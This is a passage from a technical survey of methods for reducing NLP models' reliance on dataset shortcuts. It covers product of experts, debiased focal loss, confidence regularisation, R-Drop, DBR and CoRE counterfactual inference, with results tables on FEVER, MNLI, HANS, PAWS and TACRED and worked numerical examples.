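**The bias-only model may be miscalibrated.** On FEVER, Xiong and colleagues reduced the claim-only model's average calibration error from 7.1 points to 1.7 by fitting a correction to its probabilities. PoE's accuracy then rose from 62.0% to 65.9% on FEVER Symmetric and from 84.0% to 87.1% on the development set. The label proportions of the two FEVER sets differ, which probably explains part of the development gain. A simpler correction, dividing all logits by one constant, raised the symmetric score to 63.3% but lowered the development score to 82.0%. Their image classification tests showed no consistent improvement.

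A bias-only model large enough to memorise individual training examples can also become overconfident. It then gives the correct label a high probability even where the shortcut is wrong, so both losses down-weight the conflicting examples they should emphasise. Predicting each training example with a bias-only model that was not trained on it avoids this problem.

### The results on BERT

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported the following accuracies when BERT was the usual model for such tasks. InferSent is an older sentence encoder. The bias-only model received only the claim or hypothesis, except for HANS, where it received word-overlap and syntactic features.

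| Test set | Main model | Ordinary training | DFL | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER development | BERT | 85.99 | 83.07 | 86.46 |
| FEVER Symmetric | BERT | 56.49 | 64.02 | 66.25 |
| SNLI | BERT | 90.53 | 89.57 | 90.11 |
| SNLI hard | BERT | 80.53 | 83.01 | 82.15 |
| SNLI | InferSent | 84.24 | 73.54 | 80.35 |
| SNLI hard | InferSent | 68.91 | 73.05 | 73.69 |
| MNLI matched | BERT | 84.51 | 83.95 | 84.19 |
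| HANS | BERT | 61.88 | 69.26 | 66.31 |

PoE's FEVER result looks unusually good, with a gain of almost ten points on the challenge set and no loss in distribution. Two later teams reran PoE with BERT and a claim-only model. Xiong and colleagues found a gain of 5.5 points on the symmetric set and a loss of 3.1 on the development set, while Utama and colleagues found a gain of 3.8 and a loss of 2.5. These later figures are probably better estimates of what to expect, since both teams averaged five runs.

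In the InferSent rows, where the main model is weaker, DFL lowered accuracy on the whole SNLI test set by almost 11 points and raised it by 4 on the hard part. The two scores ended up nearly equal (73.5% and 73.1%), so DFL removed the advantage on easy examples without reversing it. PoE did slightly better on the hard part and lowered accuracy on the whole set by only 4 points. As γ increased, accuracy on the whole set fell, while accuracy on the hard part rose over a wide range of values.

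On HANS, by contrast, DFL did better than PoE. With γ = 3, which scored highest on HANS of the five values tried, DFL reached 71.95%, but MNLI accuracy fell to 82.76%. In Clark and colleagues' experiments with BERT, DFL with γ = 1 also did better than PoE on HANS (69.2% against 67.9%). They suspect that combining two models makes HANS scores even less stable between training runs.

Neither loss protects against a bias that the bias-only model does not capture. Training BERT with PoE against the hypothesis-only model raised accuracy on the hard part of MNLI from 77.6% to 79.2%, but accuracy on HANS fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. Using two bias-only models together gave 78.6% on the hard part of MNLI and 68.0% on HANS.

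Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested models trained on SNLI on twelve other inference test sets. DFL and PoE both did better than ordinary training on ten of them, by between 0.2 and 3.8 points. The exceptions were the two MNLI sets, which share SNLI's biases. But the researchers tuned the correction strength on development data from each target dataset, so achieving these gains requires some labelled data from the new setting.

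### Confidence regularisation

Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularisation to avoid the loss of in-distribution accuracy. It also uses a bias-only model but discards no examples. The method trains a new model on an ordinary teacher's predictions, after raising them to a power that shrinks as the bias-only model assigns more probability to the correct label. It does not require tuning a strength parameter.

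The same idealised analysis suggests both why this preserves in-distribution accuracy and why it may remove less bias. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes which label is most probable, so with unlimited data the new model always predicts the same label as the teacher. In the two-cue example with an accurate teacher, the new model is far less confident than the teacher but still always predicts the shortcut's label, with probability 59.9% when the cues agree and 56.8% when they disagree.

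The result changes if the teacher has memorised its training labels. Suppose it assigns 97% probability to the correct label of every training example. The target for the correct label is then about 59% on aligned examples and about 96% on conflicting ones. When the cues disagree, the new model assigns only 42% probability to the shortcut's label, so it follows the content cue. Gains on a challenge set may therefore depend on how closely the teacher has fitted its training data.

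The full method gained 8 points on HANS. In an ablation, training on the teacher's unsoftened predictions alone gained 3.3 points, and using the softened probability of the correct label only as an example weight gained 4.2. MNLI accuracy stayed between 84.3% and 84.7% throughout.

Confidence regularisation usually loses less in-distribution accuracy than PoE, but often gains less on the challenge set. The table shows BERT's accuracy in Utama and colleagues' experiments. PAWS contains pairs of questions that use almost the same words in a different order, and most of the pairs are not duplicates.

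| Test set | Ordinary training | PoE | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER development | 85.8 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| FEVER Symmetric | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| MNLI matched | 84.3 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| MNLI hard, matched | 76.8 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 | 71.0 | 91.0 |
| PAWS, not duplicates | 9.8 | 49.9 | 19.8 |

On PAWS, confidence regularisation left most of the word-overlap bias in place, probably because few Quora training pairs conflict with it. Adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data helped much more. With them, ordinary training scored 71.6% on the remaining PAWS examples, and confidence regularisation scored 77.1%.

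The method also makes the model's confidence more accurate. On MNLI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.0 points after ordinary training, 7.7 after PoE and 5.4 after confidence regularisation.

### Bias-only models for unknown biases

All of these methods need a bias-only model, and so far someone has had to know which part of the input to give it. Several researchers instead give the whole input to a deliberately limited model, hoping it will learn only the shortcuts.

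Sanh and colleagues trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters against BERT's 110 million, on all of MNLI and used it as the bias-only model in a product of experts. It scored 67% on MNLI. On HANS it classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the others, so it relied almost entirely on word overlap. The researchers also examined 1,000 training examples that it misclassified with high confidence. In 43% of them it predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it predicted entailment for a pair with high word overlap. It learned both cues from the training data without either being specified in advance.

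PoE with this small model raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss, with a weight of 0.3, raised MNLI accuracy to 83.3% but reduced accuracy on the non-entailed half to 41.4%.

If the limited model is too capable, it learns both the task and the shortcuts, and PoE removes both. In the two-cue example, a calibrated "bias-only" model that used both cues would leave the main model with nothing to learn. When Sanh and colleagues used a limited model with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, but 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. Debiasing would have appeared to work if they had tested only on the non-entailed half.

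*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) trains a copy of BERT on 2,000 MNLI examples for three passes and uses it as the bias-only model. Choosing these settings did not require a challenge set. They had to give 60–70% accuracy on the remaining training examples and confidence above 0.9 on most predictions. PoE with this model scored 80.7% on MNLI and 68.5% on HANS, against 82.9% and 67.9% for PoE with a bias-only model for word overlap. The model trained on 2,000 examples captures several biases at once, so PoE down-weights more examples and loses more in-distribution accuracy. Gradually weakening the correction during training raised MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered HANS accuracy by 1.7.

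Utama and colleagues want the limited model to be overconfident, because that separates biased examples more clearly. But when Xiong and colleagues calibrated a similar model, PoE's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS. For PoE, it therefore seems better to train the limited model as Utama and colleagues do and then calibrate it.

A general bias-only model may transfer better than a targeted one. Confidence regularisation aimed at word overlap lowered accuracy by about half a point on two of four other inference datasets, while the version using the limited model raised it on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. However, one limited model that Utama and colleagues trained only guessed at random, so it is worth checking the model's accuracy before using it.

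Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, build the bias-only classifier into the main model by attaching it to BERT's third layer, since the lower layers mainly encode words and syntax. Both classifiers train together. When training the main model, examples with p_B(y) above 0.8 get a weight of 1 − p_B(y). When training the bias-only classifier, examples that the main model finds hard get less weight, which keeps the bias-only classifier from learning them. The method also adds random noise to the words that the bias-only classifier relies on most.

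This raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 71.2% and FEVER Symmetric accuracy from 55.1% to 63.8%. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.2%, while FEVER development accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.9%. Without the weights on the bias-only classifier's examples, HANS accuracy was only 64.6%, which suggests that keeping that classifier biased matters as much as the main model's loss. For images, *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and removes suspected bias-conflicting examples from the biased model's training data. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned their settings on the challenge sets, although they used the same settings for all three tasks.

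*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) replaces the bias-only model in DFL with a classifier that predicts, from the main model's internal representation, whether the main model will classify the example correctly. Orgad and Belinkov assume that the main model is using a simple cue if its success or failure is easy to predict without the label, so they reduce the example's weight. This reasoning is doubtful for failures, because examples on which a shortcut reliably gives the wrong answer also lose weight.

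Orgad and Belinkov tested this on tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment and the bias was that sentiment was linked to the writer's dialect. The average difference in recall between dialect groups fell from 0.267 to 0.240 for BERT, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.1%. When the second classifier was instead trained on dialect labels to predict the dialect group, the difference fell to 0.124 with the same drop in accuracy.

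## R-Drop and other consistency losses

Consistency regularisation needs only the main model, whereas debiased focal loss and product of experts also need a second model to represent the shortcut. It penalises differences between the model's predictions for two versions of the same example, and its effect on a bias depends on how the two versions differ. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu et al., 2021) passes the same input through the model twice, so that only the random dropout masks differ. Other methods change the input, for instance by replacing the names in a sentence.

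### How R-Drop works

Dropout trains many thinned-out versions of a network, but at test time the full network makes the predictions. R-Drop tries to narrow this mismatch by making the thinned-out versions agree. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The trainer puts a second copy of every example into the batch.
2. The doubled batch passes through the network with dropout switched on. The two copies get different random masks, so the network gives two distributions, P_1 and P_2, for the same input.
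3. The loss adds the cross-entropy of both copies.
4. The loss also adds the average of the two KL divergences between P_1 and P_2, multiplied by a constant α.
5. The gradient of the total updates the network through both passes.

For an example with correct label y, the loss is

L = −log P_1(y) − log P_2(y) + (α/2) [KL(P_1‖P_2) + KL(P_2‖P_1)]

Suppose the first of three labels is correct and the two passes give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The cross-entropies are 0.357 and 0.693, summing to 1.050. The KL divergence is 0.085 in one direction and 0.092 in the other, averaging 0.089. The total loss is 1.138 with α = 1 and 1.493 with α = 5. If both passes had given (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the penalty would be zero and the total loss would be 1.022 for any α.

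R-Drop adds no parameters and no test-time computation, but every training step processes twice as many inputs. On a German–English translation task, a step took about 10 milliseconds, against 9 for ordinary training on a batch of twice the usual size. R-Drop also needed more steps to converge. The KL penalty produced most of the gain. Translation quality rose from 34.64 to 37.25 BLEU (a score for overlap with human translations) with R-Drop, but only to 34.93 when Liang and colleagues kept the two passes and removed the penalty.

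On GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI, R-Drop raised BERT's average score from 82.85 to 84.06 and that of the larger RoBERTa model from 88.93 to 89.73. These scores may be slightly optimistic because they come from the development sets, which probably also guided the choice of α for each task. In a separate test on MNLI, R-Drop was more accurate than ordinary training (83.8%) with α = 0.5 (84.5%) but less accurate with α = 1.5 (82.3%).

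### Why R-Drop does not target a shortcut

Both passes of R-Drop receive the same shortcut, so a model that uses it consistently makes the same prediction twice and incurs no penalty. If the network in the two-cue example outputs the true in-distribution probabilities under every dropout mask, the KL term is zero and the cross-entropy is at its minimum. With unlimited data, R-Drop therefore does not change the bias, whatever the value of α.

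R-Drop can still reduce a bias indirectly, by reducing overfitting. Bias-conflicting examples lose their influence once a large network has memorised them. Memorisation probably relies on fragile combinations of features that change with the dropout mask, so the penalty should discourage it and keep the conflicting examples influential for longer. He et al. explain R-Drop's gain of about two F1 points on relation extraction with new names as a by-product of better generalisation. Better generalisation would also explain why in-distribution scores under R-Drop tend to hold or rise, as the method removes no information that helps on ordinary data.

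R-Drop could also increase a model's reliance on shortcuts, because simple cues may survive dropout better than complex ones. Suppose the shortcut contributes log-odds of 2.20 for its label in both passes, while the content cue contributes 0.39 against that label in one pass and 2.39 in the other, an average of 1.39. The model then gives the shortcut's label a probability of 86% in one pass and 45% in the other, and the KL term is 0.41. A model that ignored the content cue would have a KL term of zero, so R-Drop would favour the shortcut in this case.

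Reducing overfitting does not necessarily reduce bias. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove this for linear regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their setting, the label depends only on a core feature, which is correlated with a spurious one. They measure shortcut use by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Without a penalty and with enough data, this covariance is close to zero. They prove that the penalty strength that minimises in-distribution loss lies in a range where the covariance is positive and still rising as the penalty grows.

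The mechanism can be seen in an example with two features, where the label equals the core feature and the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Without a penalty, the core feature gets a weight of 1 and the spurious feature 0. A ridge penalty of strength 0.1 changes the weights to 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between correlated features reduces the penalty. R-Drop is not a ridge penalty, so the proof does not cover it, but tuning any regulariser on in-distribution data alone does not guarantee that it reduces reliance on the shortcut.

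High in-distribution scores with R-Drop do not show that it reduces dataset bias. AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas (2026), in *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, combined R-Drop with focal loss and reached a macro-F1 of 0.957 on tweets, but they caution that the model may have become sensitive to word patterns specific to the dataset.

### Changing the shortcut between the two versions

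The penalty does act on a shortcut if the two versions of the input differ in the shortcut. He and colleagues do this for relation extraction with a term that they call RDA. Before training, they collect all entity names in the training set into a dictionary, sorted by type. During training, they replace the names in each sentence with others of the same type and run the model on both sentences. If P is the prediction for the original and P′ the prediction for the edited sentence, the loss is

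L = −log P(y) + (β/2) [KL(P‖P′) + KL(P′‖P)]

He and colleagues replaced the plain cross-entropy with a variant of debiased focal loss, but RDA accounted for nearly all of their gain on sentences with new names. They took the substitute names from the training set rather than an outside database to avoid introducing a new vocabulary bias. They also kept real names instead of writing only "person" or "organisation", since a sentence may mention several entities of the same type.

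In the two-cue example, suppose an edit keeps the content the same and flips the shortcut value. An ordinary model assigns 97.3% probability to the content cue's label when the cues agree and 30.8% when they disagree, so each edit moves its prediction from one value to the other. For two labels, the average of the two KL divergences is half the difference in probability times the difference in log-odds, or ½ × 0.665 × 4.39 = 1.46 here. A model that uses only the content cue has no consistency penalty, but its cross-entropy is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model. The next table gives the predictions that minimise the whole loss.

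| β | Content's label, cues agree | Content's label, cues disagree | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on a balanced challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 30.8% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 43.3% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87.3% | 69.8% | 80% | 80% |
| Very large | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model switches to the content cue at a β of about 0.09. If the edit draws a new shortcut value at random, it reverses the shortcut only half the time, and the model switches at a β of about 0.18. The model unavoidably loses ten points in distribution when it gives up this shortcut.

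One advantage over weighting, shown in the last row, is that the model never learns the shortcut in reverse, however large β becomes, whereas it does under debiased focal loss with γ = 2. A consistency penalty can also work when the shortcut is right on every training example, because the edits supply the missing combinations. Weighting methods have no bias-conflicting examples to emphasise in that case.

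A simpler alternative is to train on the edited sentences with their original labels. In the two-cue example, adding a copy of every training example with the shortcut reversed makes the shortcut right exactly half the time, so ordinary training follows the content cue and there is no β to tune. A consistency penalty, however, needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled text.

A consistency penalty evens out predictions only across whatever differs between the versions of an input it compares. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that judges whether arguments are logically valid, trained with a KL penalty across 12 language versions of each argument. A comparable system without the penalty had a ranking score of 25.5 on the multilingual test and 40.4 on an English translation of the same test, while the system with the penalty scored 31.2 and 32.3. Each example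 needed 24 passes through the network, so the team trained on only about 4% of its data, which may be why the English score fell.

Similarly, replacing names with others of the same type leaves the entity types unchanged. In the sentence about Bibi and Islam, RDA would substitute another person and another religion. A model that predicts "religion" because a person and a religion appear together would make the same wrong prediction for both sentences, so the consistency loss would not penalise it.

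### Masking the words that a model relies on

RDA requires someone to know that the bias lies in the names. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a trained model to identify the suspicious words. The method has three stages.

An ordinary BERT classifier first scores every word by its influence on the probability of the correct label. DBR computes these scores with integrated gradients, a technique that moves the input in m small steps from an all-zero input x_0 to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way:

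attribution = (x − x_0) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇p_y(x_0 + (k/m)(x − x_0))

DBR treats the three words with the highest scores as suspected shortcuts. A small bias-only model then predicts the label from these words alone. If its probabilities are very uneven, DBR treats the example as strongly biased. It measures unevenness by the variance of the probabilities, which it rescales to a number s between 0 and 1 within each batch.

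In the last stage, a new BERT model trains on the original sentence and on a version in which DBR masks the suspected words with probability s. The loss is

L = −log P(y) + λ · JSD(P, P′)

JSD(P, P′) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(P′‖M), with M = (P + P′)/2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average. It is at most log 2, or 0.69, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. For the two predictions in the two-cue example, 97.3% and 30.8%, it is 0.28 instead of 1.46, so knowing a good β for RDA is little help in choosing λ for DBR. Li and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for inference and question pairs and to 3 for fact verification.

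The table gives BERT's accuracy after ordinary training, after a version of DBR that always masks the three words, and after DBR with masking by probability.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Always masking | Masking with probability s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI mismatched | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| MNLI hard | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| FEVER development | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
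| FEVER Symmetric | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| Quora question pairs | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

DBR's strength is that it loses almost no in-distribution accuracy, while its gains on challenge sets are ordinary. Example weighting also reached 68.6% on HANS, although it scored only 81.4% on MNLI, and DCT, which works on the model's internal features, gained twice as much as DBR on FEVER Symmetric. Li and colleagues took some of the competing scores from earlier publications, so small differences between methods mean little.

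Always masking did worse on every test set, which Li and colleagues attribute to the loss of genuine words. In a review that calls a film "excellent", that word strongly influences the prediction and also carries the meaning, so a model that must predict the same sentiment without it has to ignore good evidence.

Masking by probability reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a word can influence the prediction without being a shortcut. In the two-cue example, the shortcut is the stronger evidence, so the influence scores would lead DBR to mask the right cue. If the content cue were correct 95% of the time, a model that had learned the best rule would rely most on it, and DBR would mask it and push the model towards the shortcut.

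DBR's bias-only model also gives a doubtful estimate of the bias. It labelled 97% of held-out MNLI examples correctly from three words, while BERT reached 84.5% on the development set with whole sentences. The held-out examples came from MNLI's training set, on which the scoring model had already trained, and that model chose the words by their influence on the *correct* label. The choice of words, or their encoding, therefore probably revealed the label.

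### Edits that change the label

A consistency penalty is appropriate only if the edit leaves the true label unchanged. Deleting "not" from a hypothesis removes a cue for contradiction, but it also reverses the meaning of the sentence. Penalising different predictions for the two versions therefore trains the model to ignore negation. If a model correctly lowers its probability for a label from 80% to 20% after such an edit, the two-way KL penalty is 0.83, while a model that predicts 50% both times has a penalty of zero.

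*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) states the consistency condition in causal terms for images in which one variable causes another. Editing the effect should not change the predicted cause, so the penalty compares the predictions of the cause before and after the edit. Editing the cause should change the effect, so the penalty compares the new prediction of the effect with the value the effect should have after the edit. If the dataset does not label a variable, the model fills in its value first. This method uses more kinds of edits than plain consistency, but the trainer has to know which variable causes which.

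For paired inputs, the trainer therefore has to know where the shortcut is, have suitable replacements for it, and be confident that replacing it won't change the label. Names in relation extraction meet these conditions fairly well, because the sentence states the same relation whoever the people are. Word overlap in natural language inference data does not, because almost any edit that lowers the overlap also changes what one of the sentences means. Reading a sample of edited examples before training is an easy way to check how often the label changes.

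### When regularisation suppresses useful features

A penalty that does not distinguish the shortcut from the content can weaken both. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested this in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, using linear models whose input features were known causes of the label, unknown causes and shortcuts. They applied L1 (on the absolute size of the weights) and L2 (ridge, on their squares) only to the unknown causes and the shortcuts. The third penalty, EYE, combined both types and also included the weights of the known causes.

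All three penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with known causes, because those causes carried the same information as the shortcut and L1 and L2 did not penalise their weights. When the shortcut correlated partly with unknown causes, all three failed, and the model depended on the shortcut more than it did without regularisation. L1 favours few non-zero weights, so using one shortcut in place of two unknown causes gave a smaller penalty. In a neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut correlated only with known causes.

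Hong and colleagues also state as a proposition that an L2 penalty always shrinks the shortcut's weight. The two-feature regression above is a counterexample, since the penalty raised the spurious feature's weight from 0 to 0.225, and their own experiment with unknown causes also casts doubt on the proposition. The one penalty that worked in all three of their synthetic settings used a separate strength for each feature, based on its estimated effect on the label. The researchers set this effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and to 1 for everything else, so the method relied on knowing in advance which feature was the shortcut.

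On real data, moderate penalties removed the colour shortcut on images of digits. On MNLI, in which Hong and colleagues had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, penalties above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also made predictions worse.

Plain regularisation can still matter a great deal when combined with a method that targets the shortcut. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examines methods that train with masks marking the irrelevant parts of an input. For four of them, accuracy did not change with the share of examples that had masks, but it depended strongly on weight decay, which is close to a ridge penalty. A fifth was insensitive to weight decay but failed without any masks. Anyone comparing debiasing methods should therefore tune weight decay for each one, or the differences between methods may mostly reflect that setting.

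Penalties aimed at a shortcut are most useful where the bias is strongest. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) tests SITAR, a method that injects noise into a learned representation to make the classifier less sensitive to suspected shortcuts. On coloured digits where colour carried no information, and so there was no shortcut to remove, SITAR scored 69% in distribution against 74% for ordinary training. When colour matched the label on every training image, SITAR stayed above 70% on the shifted test set, while ordinary training, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice all scored 0%.

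Measuring how closely a model ties the shortcut to the task might show in advance whether a penalty will help. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data in which 99% of the examples contained a shortcut. Singh fitted one linear classifier to predict the label from the model's internal states and another to predict the shortcut, and compared the directions the two classifiers used. The penalty discourages the model from aligning these directions.

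The penalty helped where the directions overlapped. With a capitalisation shortcut in film reviews, accuracy on clean reviews rose from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. With word overlap on MNLI, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% for Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% for Gemma. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and come from a single random seed, so they need replication. The penalty had no effect on a third shortcut, a speaker label before each review, where the directions were almost at right angles. Singh takes this as a sign that mitigation was unnecessary. But in the earlier tests Llama did 30 points better on reviews with the speaker label than on clean ones, so the overlap measure seems to have missed a harmful shortcut.

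Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, make the amount of removal adjustable. Their shortcuts are topics, such as a link between food and positive reviews. One network produces a version of each text's representation x without the topic, x_c, and a second network checks that the original can still be reconstructed from it, which protects the other content. A further network f then maps both versions into a new space, with the penalty

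max(0, 1 − cos(f(x), f(x_c)) − M)

Here cos is the cosine similarity and M is a margin between 0 and 1. With M = 0, any difference in direction between the two versions is penalised. With M = 0.3, the penalty begins only when their similarity falls below 0.7, so the classifier can keep some of the topic information. Kocak and colleagues report F1 gains of about 10 points on film reviews and 2 points on business reviews. The method needs a topic label for every text, and they obtained these labels from the language model GPT-4o.

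They include the margin because they think removing a shortcut is sometimes a mistake. Humorous film reviews, for example, tend to be positive for reasons that also hold outside the dataset, and a hospital may apply a model only to records like those in the model's training data. For such cases, CURE has a second loss that pushes the two versions apart and strengthens the shortcut.

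## Counterfactual inference after training

Reweighting, product of experts and consistency losses need a new training run. Counterfactual inference keeps the ordinarily trained model, including its shortcut, and corrects its predictions at test time. For each input, it computes the model's prediction with the content hidden and the biased part still visible, then subtracts this from the ordinary prediction.

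### The causal graph

*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to questions about images, where a model may answer "yellow" to a question about bananas even if the picture shows green ones. Its causal graph has arrows to the answer from the question, the image, and a combined understanding of both. The ordinary prediction reflects all three. The counterfactual prediction cuts the arrows from the image and the combined understanding, leaving only the question's direct effect. The question can still help through the combined understanding, for example by limiting the answer to colours.

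On VQA-CP, Niu and colleagues' counterfactual method raised a standard model's accuracy from 39.7% to 49.7%. Accuracy stayed about the same (63.5% and 63.7%) on VQA v2, where the usual answers do not change between training and test data. The learned-mixin with its penalty scored about two points higher on VQA-CP but only 56.4% on VQA v2. But the counterfactual method requires training question-only and image-only branches together with the main one, so it cannot correct a model already in use.

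CoRE, a method by Wang and colleagues, represents relation extraction as a graph with three nodes: the text X, the names E and the predicted relation Y. The text determines the names, and both influence the prediction. The arrow from E to Y represents the shortcut. To isolate this shortcut, CoRE masks every word except the two names and runs the trained model on what remains. The graph describes the model rather than the world, so it cannot show whether a name's influence is legitimate.

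### CoRE's formula

CoRE computes

Y_final = Y_x − λ1 · Y_names − λ2 · Y_empty

where Y_x holds the model's scores for the full sentence, Y_names its scores for the names alone, and Y_empty its scores when the names are hidden too. Y_empty captures the model's general preference among labels. The table uses invented logits for the sentence about Bibi and Islam, with λ1 = 0.6 and λ2 = 0.1.

| Label | Full sentence | Names only | Empty input | Corrected score |
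|---|---|---|---|---|
| religion | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| no_relation | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| origin | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

The prediction changes from "religion" to "no_relation". At λ1 = 0.5 the two labels would tie, and at lower values the prediction would remain "religion". The real CoRE also corrected the prediction for this sentence. For another sentence, about Alan Gross passing his days in a Cuban military hospital, it changed "origin" to the correct "countries_of_residence".

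Wang and colleagues search values of λ1 and λ2 from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and use the pair with the best F1 on validation data for every test input. When entity types are available, CoRE also rules out relations that the types do not allow.

### How much to subtract

In the two-cue example, an accurate model's log-odds for the shortcut's label are 3.58 when the cues agree and 0.81 when they disagree. The shortcut alone gives 2.20. Subtracting λ times the shortcut-only score leaves

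- 3.58 − 2.20λ when the cues agree
- 0.81 − 2.20λ when they disagree

The content cue determines the prediction when the first number is positive and the second is negative, which holds for λ between 0.81 / 2.20 = 0.37 and 3.58 / 2.20 = 1.63. Above 1.63, both numbers are negative and the model always predicts against the shortcut.

The corrected predictions at each λ equal the ideal predictions of debiased focal loss with γ = λ, which is why the same range appeared for that loss.

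Whether a search finds a useful λ depends on the validation data. If these data have the same bias as the training data, every λ below 0.37 scores 90% here and larger values score at most 80%, so the search would leave the shortcut in place. It could even pick a negative λ1, which adds the names-only scores instead of subtracting them. Searching on such data reduces the bias only when the model relies on the names so much that its in-distribution score suffers.

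The names-only scores already include the model's bias towards some labels, so λ1 = 1 removes that bias along with the shortcut. If the empty-input scores match the label frequencies, setting their weight λ2 to −1 restores the bias. A positive λ2 shifts predictions further towards rare relations, which may raise macro-F1 and lower micro-F1.

Wang and colleagues allow the scores to be either logits or probabilities, but the choice affects which values of λ work. With probabilities, the content cue in the two-cue example determines the prediction when λ is between 0.48 and 1.18, so a value tuned on one scale may fail on the other.

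### The link with product of experts

At the lowest product-of-experts loss, the combined prediction equals the true probability p(k|x) of each label, so the main model satisfies

log p_M(k) = log p(k|x) − log p_B(k) + constant

An ordinary model at its optimum outputs log p(k|x). Subtracting log p_B(k) at test time gives the same scores, apart from a constant that is equal for all labels and does not affect the softmax. With unlimited data and the same bias-only model, the two methods therefore produce the same classifier, even if the cues depend on each other. Independence matters only for the further result that the classifier equals the content cue alone.

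*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for accuracy averaged over groups, where each group combines one label with one shortcut value. The best classifier subtracts the logarithm of each group's share of the data from the ordinary model's scores. Adding that logarithm to the scores inside the training loss can produce the same classifier. In the two-cue example, each group holds either 45% or 5% of the data, and ln(0.45 / 0.05) = 2.20, which is the amount subtracted when λ = 1.

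Real networks do not reach the ideal solution, so it matters whether the bias is removed during or after training. Suppose a network has learned only the shortcut. Its log-odds are 2.20 for the shortcut's label whatever the content. Subtraction with λ = 1 leaves zero, while a smaller λ leaves predictions that follow the shortcut and a larger λ reverses them. No λ can recover the content cue, because the network never learned it. If the network has learned the content cue at a fifth of its proper strength, the content determines the prediction only when λ is between 0.87 and 1.13. Product of experts can avoid this problem because its large gradients on bias-conflicting examples push the network to learn the content during training. Subtraction works best when the network has learned the content but underuses it, which Yang and colleagues found to be common when they rebalanced only the final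 layer.

Qian and colleagues also tried applying the subtraction during training. They trained a small convolutional text classifier to minimise the loss of its corrected predictions, then used those predictions at test time. On both datasets, F1 converged to the level of ordinary training. Because the loss was computed on the corrected scores, the network learned to make those scores match the biased labels. Product of experts adds the bias term only in training and counterfactual inference subtracts it only at test time, so both depend on a difference between training and testing.

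### CoRE on the standard test sets

The table gives the median macro-F1 over five runs for two relation extractors, before and after CoRE. TACRED-Revisit and Re-TACRED are versions of TACRED with corrected labels, and SemEval is a separate benchmark.

| Test set | LUKE | LUKE with CoRE | IRE | IRE with CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 58.8 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 64.4 |
| TACRED-Revisit | 67.5 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
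| Re-TACRED | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| SemEval | 82.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 82.3 |

CoRE raised LUKE's micro-F1 on TACRED from 72.7 to 74.6. The 4.9% improvement that Wang and colleagues report for LUKE on this dataset is relative and refers to a different score, which rose by 2.9 points. Focal loss raised that score to 59.1, and masking the names lowered it to 57.9.

In the ablation on TACRED, LUKE's macro-F1 fell from 61.7 to 59.5 without the names-only term and to 60.8 without the empty-input term. IRE's fell from 64.4 to 63.4 without the names-only term, to 63.9 without the empty-input term, and to 63.8 without the search for the weights. The names-only term therefore matters most, but using both terms works better than using either alone.

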